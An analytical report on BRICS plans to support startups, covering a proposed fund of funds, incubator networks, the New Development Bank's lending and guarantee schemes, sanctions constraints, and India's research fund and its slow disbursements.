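| Committed to ten venture funds | $94m | $282m | $376m |
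| After the venture funds' fees | $75.2m | $225.6m | $300.8m |

If each startup gets $2 million over the life of the fund, $300.8 million pays for about 150 startups, or 15 for each venture fund. Nearly a quarter of the governments' money goes on the two layers of costs. A pooled fund would also need managers, and at the same 2 per cent a year it would spend $20 million, leaving $80 million to invest. The second layer therefore costs about $5 million more in this example. Many real funds lower their fees in later years, which would leave more for startups. Managers usually also take a share of any profits, which reduces what investors get back at the end but not the number of startups funded.

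BRICS could fairly say that the $100 million had supported 150 startups, but the number that owed their funding to the scheme would be somewhere between about 38 and 150. The lower figure is how many startups the governments' own $75.2 million could fund, and it assumes that private investors would have backed the same kinds of companies anyway, while the higher one assumes that none of the private money would have come without the governments. The answer would vary by country. Investors in Bengaluru or Shanghai have many ways to put money into startups without a BRICS fund, so the scheme would probably change less there than in Addis Ababa.

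Requiring more private money for each BRICS dollar makes the venture funds larger but may exclude the smaller markets altogether. If the requirement were one private dollar instead of three, the funds would have $188 million before fees and about $150 million after them, enough for 75 startups. However, a manager in Ethiopia might be able to raise $9.4 million from private investors but not $28.2 million.

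The example also assumes an equal division between countries, which governments would have to impose. Investors would otherwise go where they see the most companies and the best chance of selling their shares. If China and India took 90 of the 150 investments, the other eight members would share 60, or seven or eight each. If one startup in five were an AI company, each of those eight countries would get one or two AI companies over the life of the fund.

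The central fund would need perhaps a year to choose the venture funds, which might need another year to find private investors. Founders could therefore wait two years after the central fund opened for a first payment.

### Brazil, Russia, China and the investors

The warmest response came from Brazil, in a magazine for potential recipients of the money. Azevedo argues that large venture capital funds have become cautious and are concentrating on developed markets, so emerging economies need their own source of capital. He notes that Brazil has the largest startup sector in Latin America, with particular strength in finance, farming and health, but that its founders still run short of capital as their companies grow. His diagnosis is reasonable, but it supports the case for a large fund focused on late-stage companies, which nobody has promised.

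Bahia Notícias covered the summit at the Indian government's invitation, but its coverage was restrained. It said the fund's size, sources of money and access criteria were still under discussion, and that any benefit to small businesses would depend on members carrying out the programmes and companies forming commercial partnerships.

Russian state media reported Modi's words with little comment. Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, said the fund should help bring in innovations that can grow. Two days earlier, it had reported that Putin hoped for support for Russia's own proposal, a BRICS investment platform. The two schemes might fit together, with the platform financing startups among other things. They might also compete for the attention of the same finance ministries, few of which will want to negotiate two new BRICS funds at once.

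China's opinion matters most because of its money and because it will chair BRICS next. Xinhua left the fund out of its Chinese summary, which is weak evidence of the government's view but suggests that China was not eager to advertise the fund.

Before the summit, Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, wrote that the fund could finance early-stage and growth-stage companies, but that the effect of this and similar schemes would depend on funding. Investors cannot judge the fund because it has no terms. In November Sameep Shastri, chairman of the BRICS Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association, was still encouraging Indian founders to look to other BRICS countries. BISEP's *Indian Startups Eye Growth in BRICS+ Markets, Says BRICS CCI Chairman* reports that he cited the scale, diversity and demand of their markets. These are reasons to look for customers there, which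 a company can do without a BRICS fund.

No member appears to have pledged money by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of a manager, draft rules or an opening date. Less than three months had passed since the summit, so the lack of news does not prove that members have abandoned the idea. As a modest first step, members could give a named group of officials a deadline for drafting the terms. Since contributions are voluntary, India could also look for two or three governments willing to start with their own money. They would still need the consent of every member, including China, to call the result a BRICS fund.

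## The incubator network and other platforms for startups

Five other measures in the New Delhi Declaration offer founders contacts and knowledge instead of capital. The leaders used firmer wording for most of them than for the fund. But by December 2026 founders could readily use only one, the Startup Knowledge Hub, a website that India had opened almost two years earlier.

| Measure | Proposed and run by | Began | What it offers | State in December 2026 |
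|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator Network | India proposed it; no operator announced | Leaders welcomed its establishment in September 2026 | Introductions to incubators and markets abroad | Agreed; no public sign of activity |
| Startup Knowledge Hub | India's commerce ministry | January 2025 | Country profiles and names of incubators | Online |
| Startup Forum | India's commerce and science ministries | Announced in 2021, held in January 2025 | Meetings between countries' startup sectors | One session with a public programme |
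| Youth Startup Platform | Part of India's agenda as chair; no operator announced | No launch date | Online contacts and voluntary exchanges | Agreed |
| Science and research repository | Modi proposed it; no operator announced | No launch date | Shared research | Agreed |

### How the network would open a market

The BRICS Incubator Network will connect incubators and "national nodal agencies" to make it easier to enter markets across borders, according to Business Standard. In Indian official usage, a nodal agency is the body a government puts in charge of a subject, so each country would presumably have one. Through the network, incubators would share their local knowledge with one another's companies. A good incubator knows which accountant to call, which hospital buys software and which official answers letters, information a founder from abroad would otherwise have to pay consultants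 for.

The agencies are meant to keep the number of relationships manageable. If each of ten members had 20 incubators, each incubator would have 180 foreign counterparts, making 18,000 possible cross-border pairs. Ten agencies need only 45 links among themselves. However, one slow agency could delay every founder in its country.

The network was on India's agenda months before the summit. In May, India's foreign minister listed it with the youth platform and the repository as initiatives on innovation, but did not mention the startup fund (Jaishankar, 2026, *Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar on BRICS@20*). He told members and partner countries that BRICS had to become "a platform for delivery".

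China, the next chair, may well continue with the idea. The day before the summit, CRI's *Incubazione tecnologica transfrontaliera* (2026), from the Italian service of Chinese state radio, presented cross-border technology incubation in its headline as a new path for BRICS cooperation. But by early December there was no public list of member incubators or national agencies, and no public report of a startup placed abroad. In late November Sameep Shastri of the BRICS Chamber of Commerce and Industry still described cross-border partnerships as part of Indian startups' "next phase of growth", according to Webindia123's *BRICS+ markets offer Indian startups room to expand, says BRICS CCI chairman* (2026).

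### The network BRICS already had

BRICS science ministers had already set up a very similar network, the Innovation BRICS Network (iBRICS), in Campinas, Brazil, in 2019, after Brazil proposed it. Its rules, updated in BRICS's *Action Plan for Innovation 2025-2030* (2025), are much more detailed than anything public about the 2026 network.

iBRICS has two main services for companies. In "cross-incubation", a startup at an incubator in one member country gets access to an incubator in another. In "soft landing", the network helps a company establish itself abroad, by working with local governments on faster paperwork and by finding local partners and investors. Its members are also to make "efforts" to open lines of credit for startups that expand within BRICS. Any science park, incubator or accelerator (a short, intensive programme for young companies) in a BRICS country can apply to join.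 A steering committee takes the applications. It has up to two members per country, who serve five-year terms without pay.

Progress was slow. Brazil organised the first meetings of this committee and of a sister committee on technology transfer only in 2022 and 2023. The working group that oversees them met in April 2023, had to postpone a meeting in Kazan in 2024, and next met in June 2025. The pandemic caused some of the early delay, and some of the rest was probably because committee members were unpaid and had other jobs. The action plan reviews the network's history but does not give the number of incubators that joined or startups that moved.

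It is unclear how iBRICS, the older network, relates to the new Incubator Network. iBRICS falls under the science ministers, while the Incubator Network was developed through the industry ministers, and the leaders' sentence welcoming the new network does not mention iBRICS. An incubator in Cairo, for example, could apply to an existing committee if the two merge, but may have to apply twice for much the same service if they stay separate.

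It is also unclear whether organisations in partner countries can join the iBRICS network. Its rules are for organisations in "BRICS countries", but in the text published by El Ciudadano the leaders also encourage partners to join "practical cooperation in areas of shared interest". An incubator in a partner country such as Nigeria could read that as an invitation, but it has no way to apply.

### The Startup Forum and the Knowledge Hub

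India announced the Startup Forum in 2021, when it last chaired BRICS. In 2023 its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said India would launch the forum "this year", according to Outlook India's *India to launch BRICS startup forum to facilitate collaborations among entrepreneurs*. The forum took place online on 31 January 2025.

Each government was to send up to two ministers or senior officials and submit details of ten startups for a virtual showcase, according to Startup India's *Administrative Circular BRICS Startup Forum 2025* (2025). The eleven countries listed could have presented 110 companies in total. Yet Startup India's *Tentative Agenda for BRICS Startup Forum 2025* (2025) set aside an hour for ministers' speeches and ten minutes to launch the Hub, with no slot for startups or investors. The showcase may have happened separately, but no results from it are public.

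Officials have also disagreed somewhat about what the forum is for. BRICS's *Joint Declaration Industry Ministers* (2025) lists it among initiatives for developing human resources. A month later, the innovation action plan described it as a place for startups, incubators, investors and public programmes to explore collaboration and market access. The second purpose is closer to what a founder needs, but serving it would require a very different event from the one in January.

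The Knowledge Hub is a small site within the Startup India portal. According to Startup India's concept note for the launch, *BRICS Startup Forum 2025* (2025), anyone can read the site and each country supplies its own information. Startup India also used the note to ask governments for links on visas, company types and rules relaxed for startups, which would save foreign founders time. In May 2025 India was still inviting the other members to contribute, according to Millennium Post's *India calls on BRICS members to increase cooperation in startups*.

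By late 2025 the Hub had profiles of all eleven countries. Ethiopia's lists three incubators and gives a total of more than 1,800 startups. The Startup India site gives Indonesia and the UAE identical figures, 37,400 startups and 11 unicorns (private startups worth at least $1 billion), which looks like a copying error. South Africa's profile gives a total of more than 31,900 startups in one line and "over 600+" a few lines later. Brazil's list of agencies and incubators includes Gupy and Loft, which are themselves startups. The Hub is usable as a list of names to look up, but its figures are too unreliable for investors to compare markets.

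In September 2026 the leaders said they appreciated the "strengthening" of the Hub and the forum but didn't name any improvement. No figures for visitors, introductions or deals are public. Outlook Business' *BRICS Summit 2026* describes a proposed portal that would link small and medium-sized businesses with lenders, technology centres and training organisations. The portal may also compete for founders' attention, and startups that are also small businesses, such as a two-person AI company, might have to register on both it and the Hub.

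### Young founders and shared research

The Youth Startup Platform is meant to put young founders in touch online and support voluntary exchanges between countries. Youth representatives had discussed access to finance and cross-border cooperation at talks in Indore, India, and their joint statement set out ten focal points for cooperation until 2030, according to the Indian policy institute IMPRI. Until the platform opens, young founders can try the Young Scientists Forum and the Young Innovators Prize, two older initiatives that the leaders recommended in the declaration.

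The research repository could be a shared journal subscription or an open archive. When Modi proposed it in 2025, he cited India's One Nation, One Subscription scheme, according to the transcript on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. Under that scheme, the government pays publishers so that public universities and research institutes can read academic journals. A BRICS version would need money and new contracts with the publishers, and it might not cover private startups. An open archive, where researchers in the member countries deposit their own papers and data, would be cheaper. Startups could use it freely, but it would hold only what researchers chose to deposit and had the right to share.

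### An Ethiopian company tries South Africa

The company in Addis Ababa that answers farmers' questions by phone might want to offer its service in isiZulu to farmers in South Africa. The two incubators in the table are on the Knowledge Hub, but it is unknown whether either belongs to the new network.

| Step | What the company needs | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a home incubator | A place at Iceaddis, for example | The incubator's own |
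| 2. Enter the network | An incubator that is a member | None published; iBRICS has an application route |
| 3. Get a referral | An Ethiopian agency that passes its file to a South African one | None published |
| 4. Find a host | Desk space and introductions, perhaps at LaunchLab | None published |
| 5. Run a trial | isiZulu recordings, an agronomist and a group of willing farmers | None published |
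| 6. Set up locally | Visas, a registered company and a bank account | South African law; no BRICS fast track published |
| 7. Sign a customer | A contract with, say, a farmers' cooperative | Ordinary commercial negotiation |

The company can already take the first step and the last two without BRICS. The network would help most with the four steps in between, which have no published procedure. For now, the founders' quickest route is to find LaunchLab on the Hub and write to it directly.

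Founders would also need money for the trip. If two founders spent $15,000 on three months in South Africa, that would use up 30 per cent of a first-year budget of $50,000. No BRICS government has said whether the home agency, the host or the company would pay. Without travel money, the network may mostly help founders with savings, who could have gone abroad on their own.

### Does a place in a foreign incubator help?

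Success stories are poor evidence of how much incubators help, because the companies that incubators accept and that can afford to travel are often already stronger. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), by Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, addressed this problem by studying Start-Up Chile, a government programme that brings founders from many countries to Santiago, and comparing companies just above the selection cutoff with similar ones just below it. The study found no evidence that cash and shared office space alone improved performance. Companies that also received business training did better, including at raising money.

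That is a warning for the BRICS network, since introductions and a desk are easier to arrange than months of good training. It also makes the iBRICS rules' joint courses for incubator managers, with time spent in each country's market, look more valuable. A manager in Johannesburg who has worked with Ethiopian companies can give better advice than one who has only exchanged emails with a ministry there. Still, Start-Up Chile is a single programme backed by one national government, and it gives founders money, which the BRICS network does not. Raising money is also different from winning customers in a new country.

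### The AI resources the platforms could share

Skilled people are the most natural resource for incubators to share. A South African host could introduce the Ethiopian company to isiZulu speakers and agronomists within a week, and the company could hire them on ordinary local terms. Bringing in an engineer from another member country is harder because each country still sets its own rules for visas and work permits.

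The innovation action plan proposes technology databanks and a common database of intellectual property and technologies available for transfer, open to institutions and companies in every member country. A founder could use the database to find, for example, that a university in São Paulo owns a useful crop-disease model, but she would still have to negotiate a licence and probably pay for it. Recordings of farmers' calls are more sensitive because the callers may have agreed only to certain uses, and privacy laws differ between countries. The public descriptions of the repository and the network contain no standard licence or rules on consent.

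None of the five measures guarantees computing time. However, Souto, writing for Brazil's presidency, reported that the BRICS science ministers aimed in June 2025 to share infrastructure so that countries could use AI more equitably. An incubator with its own GPUs could let visiting companies use them, but it would set the price and the limits itself.

The BRICS science academies wrote in their *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (Indian National Science Academy, 2026) that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". Incubators in Shenzhen, Bengaluru and Abu Dhabi could therefore expect to receive many more requests for help with AI than they make. If no one pays them for hosting visiting companies, they have good reason to offer only a few places, and to give those to companies that might become customers of local firms.

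## How earlier BRICS financing proposals fared

The New Development Bank (NDB), the one large financial institution BRICS has built from scratch, also began as an idea under consideration at an earlier summit in New Delhi. It approved its first loans four years later. Other BRICS schemes have taken longer or have yet to pay out any money, largely because of who had to contribute and what they could expect in return.

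### From a 2012 summit to a bank in Shanghai

In March 2012 the leaders of the five members considered the possibility of a new development bank. That committed them to little more than the 2026 wording on the startup fund does. But they also told their finance ministers to study the bank's feasibility, set up a joint working group and report back by the next summit, whereas the 2026 sentence includes no such instruction.

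The ministers' study found that developing countries needed finance that traditional sources did not cover, according to BRICS's *New Development Bank*. The leaders agreed in Durban in March 2013 to set up the bank, and signed its founding agreement in Fortaleza, Brazil, in July 2014. The bank opened in Shanghai a year later and received the first instalment of capital from all five founders in January 2016. That April, 49 months after the process began, its board approved the first four loans, totalling $811 million, to Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

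Each founder of the New Development Bank subscribed $10 billion of capital but paid only $2 billion of it in cash, according to the bank's *Reflecting on the First Golden Decade* (2026). The other $8 billion is callable, so the government has to pay it only if the bank cannot meet its debts. Because the shares were equal, South Africa, by far the smallest of the five economies, paid as much as China and in return got as many votes. No member has a veto.

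The founders could also expect loans. By the end of 2025 the bank's portfolio included $6.4 billion for South Africa, more than three times what the country had paid in. South Africa has to repay the loans, but a finance minister can defend a $2 billion contribution more easily when the same bank finances water pipes at home.

The NDB can lend more than its members paid in because it also borrows from investors. It borrowed $6.6 billion in 2025 and ended the year with assets of $35.6 billion, about three and a half times the cash it had received from members. Investors lend to it at low interest rates because most of its borrowers are governments, which nearly always repay. Only one loan, 0.23 per cent of the total outstanding, was in the bank's worst category. A startup fund could not borrow on this scale, since many of its companies would fail and the rest might pay nothing back for years,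 so its contributors would have to put up most of the money in cash.

By the end of 2025 the NDB had approved $43.0 billion for 139 projects and paid out $24.2 billion, or 56 per cent. Members have cancelled some loans, and the bank pays out others in stages as construction proceeds. Money can therefore arrive years after an approval is announced, and the same could happen with a startup fund that announced commitments to venture capital funds.

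### Digital projects, AI and startups

The New Development Bank (NDB) mainly finances physical infrastructure. In June 2026, for example, its board approved up to $1 billion for water, electricity and waste services in eight South African cities, according to the bank's *NDB Board of Directors Convened Its 51st Meeting in Shanghai* (2026). Digital infrastructure accounts for $300 million of the bank's portfolio, or 0.84 per cent, and transport for 45 times as much. None of the 19 projects approved in 2025 was classified as digital infrastructure.

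That somewhat understates the bank's digital lending, because it classifies mixed projects separately. In September 2025 it approved a $100 million loan to Shanghai Rural Commercial Bank, which will lend the money on to projects that may include energy-efficient data centres. A $25 million loan to City Bank in Bangladesh also covers digital infrastructure, among other things. A data centre could give startups more compute to rent, but neither loan comes with a promise of low prices for them.

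The clearest example of AI in the NDB's lending is a $320 million loan to Brazil for an 800-bed public hospital in São Paulo, with AI-based scheduling and software that helps doctors make decisions. A Brazilian startup might sell its product to the hospital, and for a young company a sale like that can be worth more than an investment. The bank's procurement rules could help, because borrowers are supposed to spend its money mainly on goods and services from member countries and need the board's approval to buy from elsewhere.

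The NDB comes closest to financing startups through a fund in India. In December 2025 it approved an investment of up to $100 million, in rupees, in the second private markets fund of the National Investment and Infrastructure Fund, a manager sponsored by the Indian government. The Indian fund will invest both directly in companies and in other funds, so NDB money could reach a startup through a venture fund. But the Indian fund focuses on energy, urban and social infrastructure, digital infrastructure and "other productive sectors", so a company that manages electricity demand with AI would fit better than one that makes a writing assistant.

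This investment shows that the NDB can legally and practically invest in a fund of funds. However, equity investments of all kinds make up only $300 million of its portfolio, the same share as digital infrastructure.

Russia wants the NDB to do more to finance innovation. According to the New Development Bank (2026), the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said at the bank's annual meeting in Moscow in May 2026 that it could become an international "bank of innovations" and help create conditions for businesses to invest at early stages. The Russian finance minister, Anton Siluanov, wanted the bank to play a key role in financing high-tech projects. In September, BRICS leaders encouraged it to "foster innovation", according to The Pioneer's *NDB crucial institution for promoting sustainable development* (2026), but they had used the same phrase in Rio de Janeiro a year earlier. They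 also encouraged the bank to be led by its members and their demand, so its lending will shift only if finance ministries ask for something other than roads and pipes.

### A voluntary fund with money it hardly spent

The NDB also manages the Project Preparation Fund, a small voluntary fund that is a more useful precedent for the startup fund than the bank itself. It gives governments grants for the studies that investors want before they finance a project. The bank's governors approved it in January 2017. China pledged $4 million that September, Russia pledged $1.5 million in October, and India pledged $1.5 million in April 2018. South Africa added $2 million in 2022. Brazil and the newer members have not contributed.

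All four contributors have paid in full, but the fund made its first payment only in 2025, eight years after its creation. It was a grant of $252,300 for a detailed report on the water supply of Kohima, a town in north-eastern India. That year the fund earned $471,000 in interest on its bank deposits, according to the New Development Bank's published accounts. It ended the year with $10.5 million, more than its contributors had paid in.

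A lack of money clearly did not cause the delay, but the accounts do not explain what did. Governments may have found small grants not worth the paperwork, or had other donors to turn to, and the bank's staff had much larger loans to process. A startup fund would get too many applications rather than too few, because thousands of founders would want its money. Without its own staff to read them, it could leave its contributions unspent for just as long.

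### Guarantees without new capital

In 2025, while Brazil was chair, BRICS began work on BRICS Multilateral Guarantees, a scheme to persuade private investors to finance projects they would otherwise consider too risky. The NDB would cover part of their losses if a project failed.

Suppose a South African company wants to borrow $50 million to build a data centre, and lenders ask for 14 per cent interest because they fear a default. The NDB guarantees the first $10 million of any loss, and the lenders then accept 11 per cent. The company saves $1.5 million in interest in the first year. If it repays the loan, the NDB pays nothing and probably earns a fee. If it goes bankrupt and the lenders recover only $42 million, the NDB pays them the missing $8 million. Each dollar of guarantee in this example supports five dollars of private lending, the low end of the five-to-ten range that BRICS (2025)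 estimated in its guidelines for the scheme.

The members agreed to pilot this inside the NDB, using the bank's existing capital and staff and starting with the bank's member countries. No finance ministry had to contribute anything, which made the plan much easier to accept. The NDB also has spare capital. At the end of 2025 it was using 17 per cent of its capital by its own measure, against a ceiling of 90 per cent.

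BRICS wanted a feasibility study for the guarantee fund by October 2025, a first set of projects by November and a system for monitoring them by December. Officials expected pilot projects to receive guarantees in 2026 but disclosed no initial sum, according to The Financial Express' *BRICS to launch guarantee fund to boost investment in member nations* (2025). At the end of 2025, the NDB's portfolio still consisted entirely of loans and equity investments. The leaders had said in Rio they looked forward to reporting progress at the 2026 summit, but by early December 2026 there was no public report of a guarantee.

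A year's delay would not be unusual. The guidelines use the World Bank as their model, where discussion of guarantees began in 1971 and a specialised agency followed in 1988. They describe those seventeen years as a period of learning by doing, which is a fair account of how a cautious lender builds expertise.

Early-stage startups would gain little from the scheme even if it worked, because they seldom borrow. It could help a more established company that rents out GPUs and has signed contracts with customers, since lenders can estimate its income. It might also help local banks lend to small firms, but the guidelines emphasise infrastructure and climate projects.

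### Research money that stays at home

BRICS countries can already finance joint research without a common fund, through the BRICS Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Framework Programme. Their science ministers signed a memorandum on cooperation in March 2015, and national funding agencies opened a pilot call for research proposals in 2016. The first projects started about a year later.

Researchers from at least three member countries apply together. The agencies assess the proposals and compare their choices, and then each agency pays its own country's researchers in local currency.

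The agencies have to coordinate closely for this to work. If each could afford only half of the good proposals and chose without consulting the others, a project with three countries would have a one in eight chance of winning all three approvals. The agencies can raise those odds by comparing their lists, but scientists in countries with little research money will still be limited in which projects they can join.

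The programme has continued since the pilot, and in 2020 the agencies used it for a special call on COVID-19. Its themes have included information technology and high-performance computing from the start, so it can pay for AI research. Because it has no common budget, there is no single account of what it has spent or what came of it. It suits universities better than companies, which is probably why the 2025 innovation action plan included a request for a separate call on innovation. A founder who joined a university's project might get data or a trained model from it, but would still need investors to build a business.

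### What sanctions do to a shared pot

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 3 March the NDB put new transactions in Russia on hold, citing "uncertainties and restrictions". Russia could not prevent this, although it owned as much of the bank as China or India did.

The New Development Bank depended on investors and payment systems outside BRICS. It sells bonds in dollars and euros, and a bank that breaks Western sanctions risks losing access to both currencies. Even at the end of 2025, about 60 per cent of its approved financing was in dollars. Continued lending to Russia could have made borrowing more expensive or impossible, and India, Brazil, China and South Africa would have borne the cost. The rating agencies S&P and Fitch both rated the bank AA+ in 2018. S&P still does, but Fitch now rates it one step lower, at AA.

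The hold was still affecting the NDB's Russian lending more than three years later. None of the 19 projects the bank approved in 2025 was in Russia, and it disbursed nothing to Russian borrowers on older loans that year. They still owed the bank about $2.1 billion. The bank's income from Russian loans fell from $97 million in 2024 to $67 million in 2025.

Russia, which has $2 billion in the bank, kept its full share and its say in running it but could not get a new loan. Siluanov chaired the board of governors from July 2025 until the Moscow meeting, and a Russian vice president, Roman Serov, took charge of the bank's operations in September 2025. In the Rio declaration, the leaders encouraged the bank to carry out its functions "in a fair and non-discriminatory manner", which could be a polite reference to Russia's position.

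More lending in members' own currencies may eventually ease this constraint. Such lending reached a record 46 per cent of approvals in 2025, and the NDB raised 25 billion yuan from bonds in China that year. But the bank also sold a $1.25 billion bond that March, and as long as it needs dollar investors, it has to consider their governments' rules.

Iran, by contrast, does not belong to the NDB. At the end of 2025, the bank's nine members were its five founders plus Bangladesh, the UAE, Egypt and Algeria. It had also admitted Ethiopia, Colombia, Uruguay and Uzbekistan, but their memberships had not taken effect. A BRICS scheme that begins with NDB members, as the guarantee pilot does, therefore leaves out Iran and Indonesia altogether.

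A startup fund with a common dollar account would immediately run into the same difficulty. Its bank might refuse a contribution from Russia or Iran, or block a payment to a startup in either country. Private investors might also avoid a fund that a sanctioned government contributes to, even if none of the fund's money went to that country. The research programme largely avoids these problems because Russia pays Russian scientists in roubles, but it does not help them buy GPUs that foreign suppliers will not sell them.

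### From proposal to payment

| Scheme | Starting point | First money | Who pays | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | Under consideration, March 2012 | Loans approved in April 2016 | Five founders in equal shares; later members pay less | Member governments, none with a veto |
| Contingent Reserve Arrangement | Treaty signed, July 2014 | None | Central banks, if a member needs help | The five founding governments |
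| Joint research programme | Memorandum signed, March 2015 | About 2017 | Each country pays its own researchers | National agencies |
| Project Preparation Fund | Approved, January 2017 | 2025 | China, South Africa, India and Russia, voluntarily | NDB |
| Multilateral Guarantees | Guidelines, June 2025 | None reported by December 2026 | NDB, from existing capital | NDB |

Under the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, the founders' central banks pledged to lend one another up to $100 billion in a currency crisis. TRANSCEND's *Have the BRICS Countries Built an Alternative to the World Bank* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that the arrangement still appeared not to be operational in mid-2026. Emergency credit is meant to go unused in normal times, so the lack of payments is not in itself a failure. But in 2025 the members were still revising the treaty they signed in 2014.

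Projects that need no capital can move much faster. Officials first proposed a BRICS knowledge portal on 26 February 2026, and finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed it on 13 August, according to the New Development Bank (2026), which runs the portal. It is now online. The incubator network is more like the portal than the NDB, although someone still has to run it.

Among the schemes that need money, the NDB had two advantages. The leaders gave named ministers a question to answer by a set date, and every contributor could expect to borrow. Equal shares also prevented a dispute over control, though few poorer countries could afford an equal share today. The research programme was quicker because each government controls its own money, which avoided that dispute. The guarantee scheme has no such dispute over contributions but has still missed its dates, so agreement on money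 is not enough to keep a scheme on schedule.

The startup fund most resembles the Project Preparation Fund. Contributions to both are voluntary, and both support projects at too early a stage for ordinary lenders. But the Project Preparation Fund gives grants to governments, so its managers don't have to predict which projects will succeed or earn a return. Managers of a startup fund have to judge private companies, attract other investors and explain losses. If each country instead funded its own founders, the research programme would be the better comparison.

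These precedents suggest roughly how long a founder might wait. If the startup fund moved at the NDB's pace from September 2026, it would approve its first investments in October 2030. At the research programme's pace, the first money would arrive in late 2028. If the startup fund took eight years, as the Project Preparation Fund did, the wait would last until late 2034, even if the members had created it at the summit. Three or four years is a long time for any young company, and an AI company would probably find the models and chips it planned to use obsolete by then.

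The members could save time by putting the startup fund under the NDB's management. The bank already has a legal seat, auditors and experience investing in funds. It must keep the Project Preparation Fund's money separate from its own capital, and a similar rule would protect the bank from startup losses. Countries outside the bank can contribute to the Project Preparation Fund if its board approves, so Indonesia could in principle join a startup fund with the same rules. The limits on business in Russia would still apply.

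India will remain well placed to suggest this after it hands the BRICS chair to China. In May 2026 the NDB's governors elected India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, as their next chair and chose India to host their 2027 meeting. The governors are preparing the bank's strategy for 2027 to 2031, which could include a startup fund if enough of them want one.

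## India's public funds for research and startups

The BRICS fund is still under consideration, but India already has two public funds that finance technology companies through intermediaries. The larger, the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, is planned to total 1 trillion rupees (Rs 1 lakh crore, or about $11 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar) over six years. The other is a fund of funds for startups with 100 billion rupees (Rs 10,000 crore). Only companies controlled by Indian residents can use the research fund, and by early September 2026 very little of its money had reached them.

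### Modi's three requests

At the business forum on 11 September, Modi asked the BRICS Business Council, which represents companies in the member countries, for a report on removing the ten biggest trade barriers between members, support for 100 startups a year to grow in other BRICS markets, and 1,000 new business partnerships. He also wanted a yearly review of all three, according to The New Indian Express' *From cutting trade barriers to 1000 business ties* (2026).

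The startup target is modest, at about ten companies a year for each of ten members. If each company spent $15,000 on three months abroad, like the Ethiopian founders described earlier, the total would be $1.5 million a year. Large companies on the council could pay that without waiting for a BRICS fund. The partnership target is easier to meet formally, because two companies can quickly sign a memorandum and never trade. The first annual review would fall in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

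Business Standard reported that the Bharat Innovates expo, where the leaders saw the 37 Indian ventures, offered live demonstrations and startup showcases. The three requests and the expo were new in September, but the Indian cabinet had already approved the research fund in July 2025 and a second round of the fund of funds in February 2026.

### From the budget to a fund manager

The government lends the research fund its money for 50 years without interest, under financial rules from the Department of Science and Technology (2026). During that time, the fund puts any money it gets back from companies into new ones. If it cannot repay the full loan after 50 years, the government will write off the difference. The fund's managers can therefore wait a long time for returns and take risks that an ordinary bank would refuse.

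The fund belongs to the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a public body whose governing board the prime minister chairs. The foundation supplies money to "second-level fund managers" rather than choosing companies itself. These managers can be venture capital funds, development banks, other lenders or public research organisations. Quality counts for 80 per cent of a commercial manager's score and cost for 20 per cent, but the government can appoint public bodies directly.

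The foundation lends to public bodies and lenders but buys stakes in venture funds. It can share a venture fund's proceeds with private investors in several ways, according to the Anusandhan National Research Foundation's *Implementation Guidelines* (2026). In one of these, the public money is paid first but earns a low return, such as 5 to 6 per cent a year.

Suppose the research fund and private investors each put Rs 100 crore into a venture fund, and the research fund accepts a return of 5 per cent a year. After ten years it is owed Rs 163 crore. If the venture fund then sells its companies for Rs 400 crore, the private investors get Rs 237 crore before the manager's share of the profit, compared with Rs 200 crore under an equal split. But if the companies sell for only Rs 150 crore, the research fund takes all of it and the private investors get nothing. These terms reward investors who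 are already confident, but would do little for those who avoid new technology because they fear losing everything.

The guidelines also allow an equal split, or an arrangement in which public money is repaid last in return for a higher rate. Repaying public money last would protect private investors best, by shifting risk to taxpayers.

### What a company can get

The Technology Development Board (TDB), a government body founded in 1996, was one of the first two managers. It lends at 3 to 4 per cent over 12 to 15 years, according to TDB's *RDIF*. A borrowing company must cover at least half of the project's cost with its own money or private funding. TDB pays out the loan in stages as the company meets its milestones. The scheme offers no grants.

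For example, an Indian company that wanted to spend Rs 20 crore on a speech model for farmers could borrow up to Rs 10 crore. At 3 per cent, the interest would be Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees) in the first year, against Rs 1.2 crore on a commercial loan at 12 per cent. Under the guidelines, these loans are expected to be unsecured, so the founders should not have to pledge their homes. But the company would still have to repay the loan if farmers did not use the product, whereas it would not have to repay an investor who had bought shares.

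TDB can also provide up to a quarter of the money a company requests by buying shares. It cannot invest more than the founders have paid for their own shares, which is a tight limit for young companies because their founders have often put in years of work but little cash. It also cannot own more than 25 per cent of the company. Alternatively, TDB can make a loan and later convert up to 20 per cent of it into shares at a discount if the company raises money at a much higher valuation.

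Projects must have reached level 4 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, roughly the point at which the technology works in a laboratory, so the earliest and riskiest stage is excluded. In its rules, the department cites a 95 per cent failure rate for science-based companies between their first investment and their next large round. A lender charging 3 per cent could not survive losses at that rate. If the loans ran for 15 years with all principal and interest due at the end, the lender could lend about a third of its money to companies that repaid nothing and still break even, before running costs, on the interest from the rest.

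### Promised and paid

The government allocated the research fund Rs 20,000 crore for the financial year ending in March 2026, but the department had spent none of it by January, according to LexisNexis (2026). The budget for the following year included another Rs 20,000 crore. TDB released the first payments on 13 May 2026 to five startups, including the satellite company Dhruva Space, according to Entrepreneur India's *Five Startups Secure Initial Funding Under Government’s RDI Programme* (2026).

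TDB promised Rs 2,192 crore to 22 companies: 14 startups, five small or medium-sized firms and three listed companies. It had paid out about Rs 102 crore when its secretary, Rajesh Kumar Pathak, gave these figures in Business Standard's *TDB selects 13 cos under RDI fund's second cohort* (2026).

| Stage | Rs crore | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the research fund over six years | 100,000 | July 2025 |
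| Allocated to TDB | 3,000 | September 2026 |
| Approved for 19 further managers | 7,131 | October 2026 |
| Promised by TDB to 22 companies | 2,192 | September 2026 |
| Paid by TDB to companies | about 102 | September 2026 |

TDB had therefore paid less than 5 per cent of what it had promised. Pathak expected the rest to take two or three years, depending on the projects. This is reasonable, because paying in stages gives a lender more control over how a company spends the money. TDB's commitments to the 22 companies alone equalled two-thirds of the roughly Rs 3,260 crore it had committed in its previous thirty years.

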